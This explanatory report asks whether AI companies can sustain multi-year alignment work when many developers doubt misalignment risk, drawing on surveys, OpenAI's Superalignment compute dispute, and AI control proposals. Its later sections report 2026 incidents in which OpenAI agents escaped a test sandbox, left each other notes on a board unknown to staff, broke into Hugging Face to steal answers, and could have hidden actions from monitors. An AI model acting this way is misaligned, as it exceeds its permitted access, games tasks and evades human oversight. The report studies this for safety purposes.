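# Can a multi-year AI alignment effort be sustained when most developers doubt the risk?

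## The question, and what developers believe about the risk

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend and accept human correction. It is partly a research field and partly a set of engineering duties inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alignment is needed because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, but developers can't tell from a good score what the model has learned to aim at.

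The think tank CNAS (2026) describes a small example in which developers trained an agent, a program that acts on its own, to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else on new courses, the agent still ran to the right-hand edge instead of to the coin. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, as its developers intended, but the two behaviors looked the same during training.

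The same error would matter much more in a system that can write software, work unattended and use the internet. Misalignment risk is the chance that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend and causes serious harm. In the worst case, known as takeover, AI systems gain so much control that people cannot win it back. Criminals who use AI to write malware pose a different danger, because the system does what its user wants.

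Some of the work against misalignment is open-ended research, such as finding better training methods or learning to interpret a model's internal computations. Much of the rest is routine. Someone has to build monitors that flag suspicious actions, limit what a model can access, run tests before each release and read the results carefully. A safety team cannot do all of this alone, because it needs computing time, access to the newest models and the cooperation of colleagues whose main job is to ship a product.

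All this is preparedness work, meaning work against a harm that has not yet happened and may never. Such work is hard to sustain even when everyone believes in the harm, because success looks the same as nothing happening. At AI companies, many of the people whose help it needs believe in the harm only a little or not at all. Could those companies keep up an alignment effort for years without letting its quality slip?

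### Where "one to three years" comes from

Discussions of such an effort often assume that it would last one to three years. The figure comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Greenblatt placed second among 413 entries in a forecasting contest in 2025, according to the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by political will, which is roughly how much governments and companies would give up to make AI safe.

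Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. In Plan C, the only time available is the leading company's head start of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team does the work inside a company that gives it little support and limited compute. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and it is the main scarce resource inside AI companies. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

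One to three years is therefore not an estimate of how long the technical problem takes to solve. It is the time that a willing government might be able to buy. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, describes the same family of plans in more political detail. In Plan B, writes Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it on alignment research that AI systems themselves carry out. Plan B also involves sabotaging rival projects that will not cooperate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

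Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. This policy scenario, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses a revised version of the plans. One of the co-writers, Eli Lifland, estimated the odds of a takeover under each plan, assuming the attempt starts in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the figures as chances of avoiding a takeover, which the table converts to chances of a takeover.

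| Plan | Who has to be willing | What safety work gets (Greenblatt) | Chance of AI takeover (Lifland, from Hamamoto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and others, under a deal they can verify | About 10 years | 28% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 50% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 60% |
| D | A handful of employees | A small team, limited compute | 75% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | No estimate |

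Lifland puts the takeover risk under Plan A at 28%, four times Greenblatt's 7%, but is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Both estimates are personal judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. The two forecasters agree that risk rises as willingness falls, but they are co-authors, so their views are hardly independent.

Plan B, which supplies the multi-year figure, is unlikely to be followed even in its proponents' view. Greenblatt and four of his *AI 2040* co-authors gave it an 8% to 15% chance of being the path taken, against 25% to 50% for Plan D, Hamamoto reports. Marsh also expects Plan C or D. On those paths no government secures time for alignment work, and how much gets done depends on what people inside the companies will accept. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes company staff and their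 leaders the people who matter. Time alone would not be enough, either. *AI 2040* rejects Plan C partly because the plan's safety teams would probably be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

### What researchers and company staff believe

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of staff at the leading AI companies whether they think misalignment is a real danger. The available evidence is a large survey of mostly academic researchers, a small survey with better questions, and a petition.

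*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to respond, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk, which here means catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and hype, at 5.1%, was also more common than either existential risk or alignment and control.

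The other nine-tenths do not necessarily dismiss the danger, because the question asked only for a single top worry. A researcher who thinks a takeover fairly plausible but worries more about disinformation counts under disinformation. Surveys that ask for probabilities give very different results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that in one such survey, by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust that method because, in their view, it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair complaint, but their own question does not measure how many researchers think the risk is real.

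The UCL sample has other limits. Some 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the survey is weak evidence about the people who build frontier models. Only about 4% of those invited gave usable responses; the published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The answers are more than two years old. Two findings do bear on developers. Respondents in firms agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Among the 51% of respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of the others.

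Severin Field's survey is much smaller, with 111 respondents from 1,090 emails, and only 18 worked in industry. Some of the safety researchers were recruited through a fellowship programme in their field, which biases the sample towards concern. The survey is still useful because it tests the reasons people give for not worrying. Field found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures total more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

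On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry respondents averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. But industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than academics or safety researchers with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Answers from eighteen people are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer can doubt catastrophic risk without objecting to safety work.

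Some of the doubters know little about the argument. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that better explanation would help. It might, but doubt could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger far-fetched seldom read about it.

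More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement, in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The signers saw "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A week later, more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

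On the day the statement came out, AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated what share of each company's staff had signed it. The blogger thezvi reprinted the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. At Anthropic, 9.8% of staff had signed (546 of the 5,567 listed on LinkedIn), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

These shares are rough because the headcounts come from LinkedIn profiles rather than payroll records, and neither the signatures nor the headcounts separate developers from other staff. The copy of the list of names in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a recruiter, an account executive and a security officer at Google's cloud business. Google's true share is probably even lower, because the signers come from all over the company, while a headcount of about 10,000 can cover only part of it.

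A signature is weaker evidence of belief in misalignment than the headlines implied. The statement mentions loss of control but does not use the word "misalignment", and its request is about tools for a possible future slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. thezvi, who admired the wording, argued that it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger.

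The comments that akrolsmir copied support this. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce misalignment would not keep up with the pace of new models. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down later. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but still wanted safety mechanisms built as a precaution. Kratzer's comment is the most encouraging for a long alignment effort because he supports preparing for a harm he does not expect.

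Signing also required little sacrifice, at least at some companies. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company helped shape the text. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. No signer promised compute or agreed to hold back a product. A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Some employees will have disliked the appeal to government or never have seen the text. Others may have found it too weak, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did.

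A few insiders go much further than the statement. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger chose alignment as a career, and the views of people who make that choice are a poor guide to what other developers believe.

Many developers doubt the risk, but whether most do is unknown. The answer probably differs by company, since Anthropic's staff signed the statement at about five times the rate of Google's. The signatures also suggest a gap between ranks. According to thezvi, far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed, compared with about 4% of staff overall at the three companies. Any order to take alignment seriously may well come from leaders who are more worried than the people who have to carry it out.

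### Three kinds of doubt

A developer who doubts the risk may hold one or more of three beliefs: that the harm will not happen, that it is too distant to matter now, and that existing methods already suffice. Each belief puts a different part of an alignment effort at risk.

The belief that the harm is too distant threatens the alignment budget, because a manager can accept the whole argument for alignment and still prefer to pay for it next year. Inside an AI company, that preference has an immediate effect, since safety experiments compete for compute with training the next product. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. That view has become harder to defend. Field defined AGI as AI that beats the best human scientists at research, and 18 months later *Pacing the Frontier* said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating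 AI research.

The belief that the harm will not happen can make developers less diligent. Field found that 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own, which would leave nothing to misalign. A mandate, meaning a demand backed by a law, a regulator, a customer or top management that staff cannot simply decline, can protect a budget from people who think this way, but it has far less influence over how hard they look for flaws. An engineer who is sure that a flaw does not exist will run the required test, see a pass and move on. A colleague who suspected a flaw would have tried ten variations, but both would file the same report.

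Developers who believe existing methods suffice may be less willing to delay a release. About 35% of Field's respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Someone who thinks so may fund alignment research, and even do it well, but still see no reason to hold back a finished model over an unexplained result. Those arguing for delay lack a completion test, an observable check that tells an outsider whether the work has been done well enough. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google, wrote in a comment in akrolsmir's copy that no test yet shows whether an AI "will keep behaving well when it matters". Without such a test, the case for delaying a launch rests on one person's unease. The usual result, as Grace Atwood of Anthropic described it in another comment, is that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race".

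How much developers' beliefs matter depends on whether people or AI models do the work. Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, described the change in a comment on the statement. A year earlier Cloud had written code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now Cloud gives high-level instructions and Claude runs the experiments.

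If alignment research goes the same way, an effort may no longer need hundreds of convinced researchers. A small group with plenty of compute could run experiments that once took a department, whatever the rest of the company thought. The main difficulties would then be getting compute, which doubters elsewhere in the company help to allocate, and reviewing the work. Review becomes harder as output grows, because a model can produce a hundred plausible safety analyses in the time a person needs to check one properly. A reviewer who expects no trouble will be tempted to approve them without a proper check. The model that writes the analyses may also have the defect they are supposed to find.

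### Decoupling, and where to look for evidence

Organizations found ways to satisfy a demand without doing the work long before AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them, and that following those rules to the letter would often get in the way of daily work. So managers keep the formal structure in place for outsiders to see, while staff work much as before and nobody inspects too closely. This gap between formal structure and daily work came to be known as decoupling.

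Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell extended the idea in 2012, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. Meyer and Rowan had described a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell added a gap between means and ends, in which people faithfully do what a policy requires, but their work has little to do with the result the policy was meant to produce. They expected this second gap to become more common as outside monitoring made it harder to ignore a policy altogether.

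Both gaps could open at an AI company that publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which AI dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If staff skip the tests before a busy launch, practice no longer matches policy, and an auditor with access to the records can catch it. But staff might run every test on time using tests that cannot detect a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. An auditor who compares the records with the framework would then find nothing wrong, even though the company is no safer. Doubt contributes to both gaps, but the second can open even when people are trying hard. Closing it takes an independent check, a review by people whose pay and careers do not depend on the organization, and those reviewers have to ask whether the tests work as well as whether they were run. Otherwise the company can end up with a paper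 plan, one that satisfies reviewers but could not work if used.

No company has yet completed a multi-year alignment effort, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Six useful comparisons are the repair of computers for the year 2000, Microsoft's security programme, the US smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003, oil companies' spill plans, the reassessment of tsunami risk at Japanese nuclear plants, and the US Navy's submarine safety programme compared with NASA's space shuttle programme. Within AI, two more are OpenAI's long-term safety teams and the safety frameworks that some laws now require. In all eight cases, somebody ordered or promised preparation for a harm that many of the people involved thought unlikely. There are enough public records of each to trace how the work was funded and checked, and in most cases a later event or inspection showed how good the work had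 been.

That last condition skews the sample toward disasters, because they bring official inquiries that can demand emails, budgets and testimony, whereas a plan that quietly works leaves few records. Famous failures are therefore overrepresented, and counting them would not show how often required preparation fails in general. These cases are more useful for showing how an effort decayed or survived, such as who stopped asking questions, which budget was cut first, and what a reviewer accepted. Hindsight also distorts them, because the same doubts look reckless after a disaster and sensible after a quiet decade, although the evidence available at the time may have been the same. Controlled studies avoid this problem because researchers choose their subjects before anyone knows the outcome.

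## OpenAI's long-term safety teams, 2023 to 2026

The closest precedent for a multi-year alignment effort comes from OpenAI. In July 2023, the company set up a team called Superalignment, gave it four years to solve its problem and promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then. It closed the team in May 2024, after ten and a half months. OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since. In the summer of 2026, its models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI paused some training over safety for the first time.

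### The promise

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), named Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, as the team's leaders. They wanted to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The plan could not work without that compute. To check the system, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them.

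Top management had made the demand, and no regulator or customer required it. Sutskever and Leike conceded that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "seems far off now", although they thought it could arrive within the decade. Under a rough completion test in a footnote, a solution would count only if the evidence for it convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. That test applied to the team's results, but OpenAI offered no comparable way to tell whether the company was keeping its own commitments.

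Leike, at least, thought the offer was generous. He wrote on Twitter that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one and that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post went further, reporting in a headline that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

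### What 20% could mean

OpenAI had actually promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", a much less definite amount. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, one of whom said that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk in year four.

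To illustrate the gap between these readings, suppose OpenAI's July 2023 compute could do at most 100 units of work in one year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by the team's closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | About 17 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | About 4 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | About 1 |

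All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. That rules out the most generous reading of the promise, but OpenAI may or may not have broken its promise under the other readings. A team that got one unit in its first year would have been on schedule under the last row of the table. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that most of the compute is still to come.

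OpenAI said it was dedicating the compute to the alignment problem, not to the new team specifically. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work done anywhere in the company toward that commitment.

The words "to date" reduced the promise further, because they fixed the base at July 2023 while the company kept acquiring chips. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, its capacity over the four years would be 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in all. The most generous reading of the promise, 80 units, would then be 2% of the total, and the other two readings 0.5%. Someone who had read only the newspaper headline would have expected 20%, or 800 units.

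The promise would have been much harder to shrink if OpenAI had stated it as a number of chips, or as a fixed share of each budget and named someone to report on it. Without those terms, the people relying on the 20% could not show that anyone owed it to them.

### How the team lost out

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so keeping a four-year promise meant providing for it in sixteen successive budgets. Between budgets, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said senior staff routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

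OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn, so this account relies on anonymous insiders, who may have talked because they were unhappy. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The insiders disagreed about when the team's compute shortages began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute, had voted for the firing. He lost his board seat and never returned to work. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the start.

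On both accounts, publishing the commitment did little to protect it. If that lone source is right, even a cofounder in good standing could not get the company to deliver what it had promised. The majority account implies that the promise depended entirely on Sutskever's position and no longer held once he fell out with Altman.

In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, who would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team's ten months were too short to show whether those ideas would have worked, and nobody got to apply the completion test in the footnote.

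Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. In a joint post giving their reasons, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach to safety based more on testing the models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop", than on theories about how to make future models safe.

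This argument is reasonable, since researchers usually learn more from a system they can test than from one they have to imagine, and neither Altman nor Brockman denied the danger. Still, it treats the harm as too distant to deserve much of today's budget. It also makes Superalignment sound more theoretical than it was. The original announcement had said that researchers could study many of these problems on existing models, and the December paper reported such a study.

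Outsiders learned about the missing compute only because insiders took the risk of disclosing it. Departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI or forfeit equity they had already earned, and some of Kahn's sources feared that loss. Altman said he had not known of the clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its exit paperwork. No independent check existed that could have found the shortfall in time to help the team.

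Safety researchers kept leaving after the closure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company. Kokotajlo had resigned that April, so his count is an outsider's estimate. He attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up" rather than to a coordinated protest. He also thought that the majority's beliefs and everyone's incentives shaped which views were considered reasonable inside the company. If so, each resignation left the remaining safety researchers slightly more isolated.

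### The teams that followed

OpenAI's later teams had different jobs from Superalignment, though news reports have sometimes failed to distinguish them. AGI Readiness, under Miles Brundage, worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI, so it was never a replacement for a technical research group with a claim on compute. Brundage left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*), and OpenAI dissolved the team.

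Sources disagree about the role of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Upheaval* calls it the group tasked with keeping AI development safe and trustworthy. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a narrower role, promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 and that the team had seven employees when the company moved them elsewhere. Platformer's account is better reported and fits the team's name. The team tried to align the company with its mission, so its closure is little evidence of whether OpenAI was making its models safer. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August 2026.

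The Preparedness team matters most here because its job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added a correction at the top because an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, OpenAI said that only the team's leadership had changed. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

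Both sides say that separate senior people are in charge of separate dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Whether this arrangement counts as a team depends partly on how "team" is defined. It would be more useful to know who can stop a launch, but the published accounts don't settle that.

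There is a good case for distributing safety staff across teams. Colleagues may send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and its members may work too far from the models to understand what they are assessing. The Next Web points out that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason and considered it an improvement. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment members continued similar projects in their new teams. Work on present and future safety was also never clearly separate, since researchers hired to work on AGI risks had developed some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots.

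However, when safety staff are dispersed, no one person sees all the risks at once, and the people who must say "stop" work inside the teams that want to ship. A central team also gives regulators and reporters someone to hold responsible.

Spreading safety researchers across product teams also makes it harder for outsiders to track what safety work receives. With Superalignment, Kahn could compare one team's compute with one public promise and find that the team had received less. If fifty safety researchers each draw on a different product team's budget, no outsider can add up the total, and a cut to any one of them will look like ordinary management. Working close to the engineers probably does help with building tests and monitors, but the decision to halt a launch seems safer with someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

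### The break-in at Hugging Face

For three years the case for all these teams had rested mostly on argument. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model still in testing escaped from a locked-down test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal answers. The models were pursuing success at a task by means their developers had not intended, and no criminal had directed them.

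The agents had been preparing for months. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they left each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know existed and got into four other services. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had monitors but focused them on the work it considered most dangerous. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledges that they did not cover every run in which models used tools.

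OpenAI responded immediately by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let workloads resume one by one under tighter controls. On August 7 it also slowed work on Astra, its next model, because early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

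On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers looked for better evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Many other workloads also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

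OpenAI now requires automated monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to halt the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, whereas the 20% figure from 2023 referred to the company's compute as a whole. Engineers can measure how much compute the monitoring uses, and they can't switch it off without breaking a rule.

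OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent, Forlini reported. Astra's test results were a separate reason, since the company's framework called for a pause at the Critical level. The break-in may still have prompted the safeguards, since OpenAI's own announcement lists it first and the company froze the research clusters straight after it. Some safety experts argued in Fortune that the models behind the break-in might already have crossed the line at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. If they were right, the written policy was not enough on its own in July, and OpenAI enforced it only after a second alarming model.

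Delays to frontier research are expensive, and OpenAI spoke of "great cost". Outside experts estimated that the computing for investigating the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Concern varied across the industry, however, and Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

### Does an incident buy lasting effort?

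By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the disclosure. Superalignment lasted more than twice as long, so it is too early to call the new effort durable. But it is possible to judge which parts of it OpenAI has kept up while working to a launch schedule.

OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after delaying it. The delay was short for a model in the company's highest danger category, but its length is poor evidence of how careful OpenAI was. The company said that before release it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Its willingness to inconvenience paying customers suggests that the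 precautions were more than a formality.

Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company was reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour by its agents.

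The second pause is the best sign so far that habits changed, because the September incident was much smaller than the July one and the company could have patched the error and carried on. But the repeat also shows that weeks of hardening had left a gap.

Outside reviewers found more gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis of the break-in in August, on the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report. In October the two groups described several new vulnerabilities they had found in an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Reuters noted that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

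In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told it was for how he had communicated with METR, an outside reviewer, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave few details, and an outsider cannot tell who is right. The researchers worried that colleagues would now speak less freely. That could happen whoever is right, because staff who work with outside reviewers have seen that a mistake, or an accusation of one, can get them fired.

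OpenAI continued to give outside reviewers access, announcing on November 16 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce were starting assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Superalignment had no comparable arrangement. If METR had been able to inspect compute budgets in 2023, the dispute over the missing 20% might have surfaced within three months.

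Incidents seem to win support for some kinds of safety work more readily than others. A break-in exposes a specific vulnerability, and everyone can agree on what it would mean to fix it. That makes monitoring and isolation easy to justify, even to someone who thinks talk of an AI takeover is fanciful. Superalignment worked on how to supervise systems that did not exist yet, and the break-in gave that research no comparably specific problem to fix. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no amount, which one would want to see after 2023.

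### What ten convinced people can do

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a rushed company that occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously, whereas many alignment plans assume that the company doing the work believes in it. The ten employees who do take misalignment seriously have perhaps 3% of the company's compute and very little political capital. They keep their jobs by making it "easier for the company to let them do their thing than to fire them".

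Such a group can gather evidence of danger, install safeguards and do some alignment research. Everything it installs must take few resources and be easy for others to work with, because colleagues will undo any measure that makes their work harder. Shlegeris therefore favours safeguards that are complex only for the team that runs them. Researchers outside the company can help by developing methods that the group can import. Within these limits, Shlegeris thinks ten people could reduce the risk substantially, and that ten is "much better than zero".

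Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that can be done without making anyone's workflow harder. Production systems are complicated, and even asking another team for information takes up its time. He said a likely exception was for the ten to check records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disturb fewer people, especially if the checks also produced something the company wanted anyway.

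Shah also thought 3% of compute was too much to expect. At a company with about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of the headcount. Safety work needs less compute than building new models, and the company will value it less, so Shah lowered the estimate to 0.3%. Another participant, who had persuaded Shlegeris of the higher figure, answered that much of what the ten wanted would be plainly reasonable on other grounds too, which would help them get more than their share. Shah did not consider the disagreement decisive, because a team could do useful safety work even with 0.3%.

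OpenAI's record supports Shah's view on compute. Superalignment had about 25 people at the end, a public pledge and, for a while, the chief scientist, yet its requests for extra chips still failed. Those requests competed with other uses of the same chips but did not complicate anyone's workflow. A smaller group with no pledge should expect to do worse. One commenter on Shlegeris's post said that 3% of a company's compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. The earlier illustration supports this, since 3% of 4,000 units is 120 and the promise was 80 at most. With slower growth the comparison could come out differently, but 3% is clearly a lot to give a team whose purpose the company doubts.

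The safeguards of August 2026 support Shah's other point. Engineers had to move their work to new systems, some experiments stopped for weeks, and an unexplained alert can now halt anyone's training run. Even monitoring was only a partial exception. Reading the records disturbs few people, but acting on them means interrupting a colleague.

If monitoring a workload takes 20% as much compute as the workload itself, as OpenAI estimated, a ten-person team with 3% of the company's compute could monitor 15% of its activity, provided the team did nothing else. With Shah's 0.3%, it could monitor 1.5%. These figures are rough, because the overhead varies a great deal and simpler monitors use less compute. They suggest that a small group could monitor the most dangerous runs but would have to leave the rest unwatched, which is close to what OpenAI was doing when its agents set up their message board.

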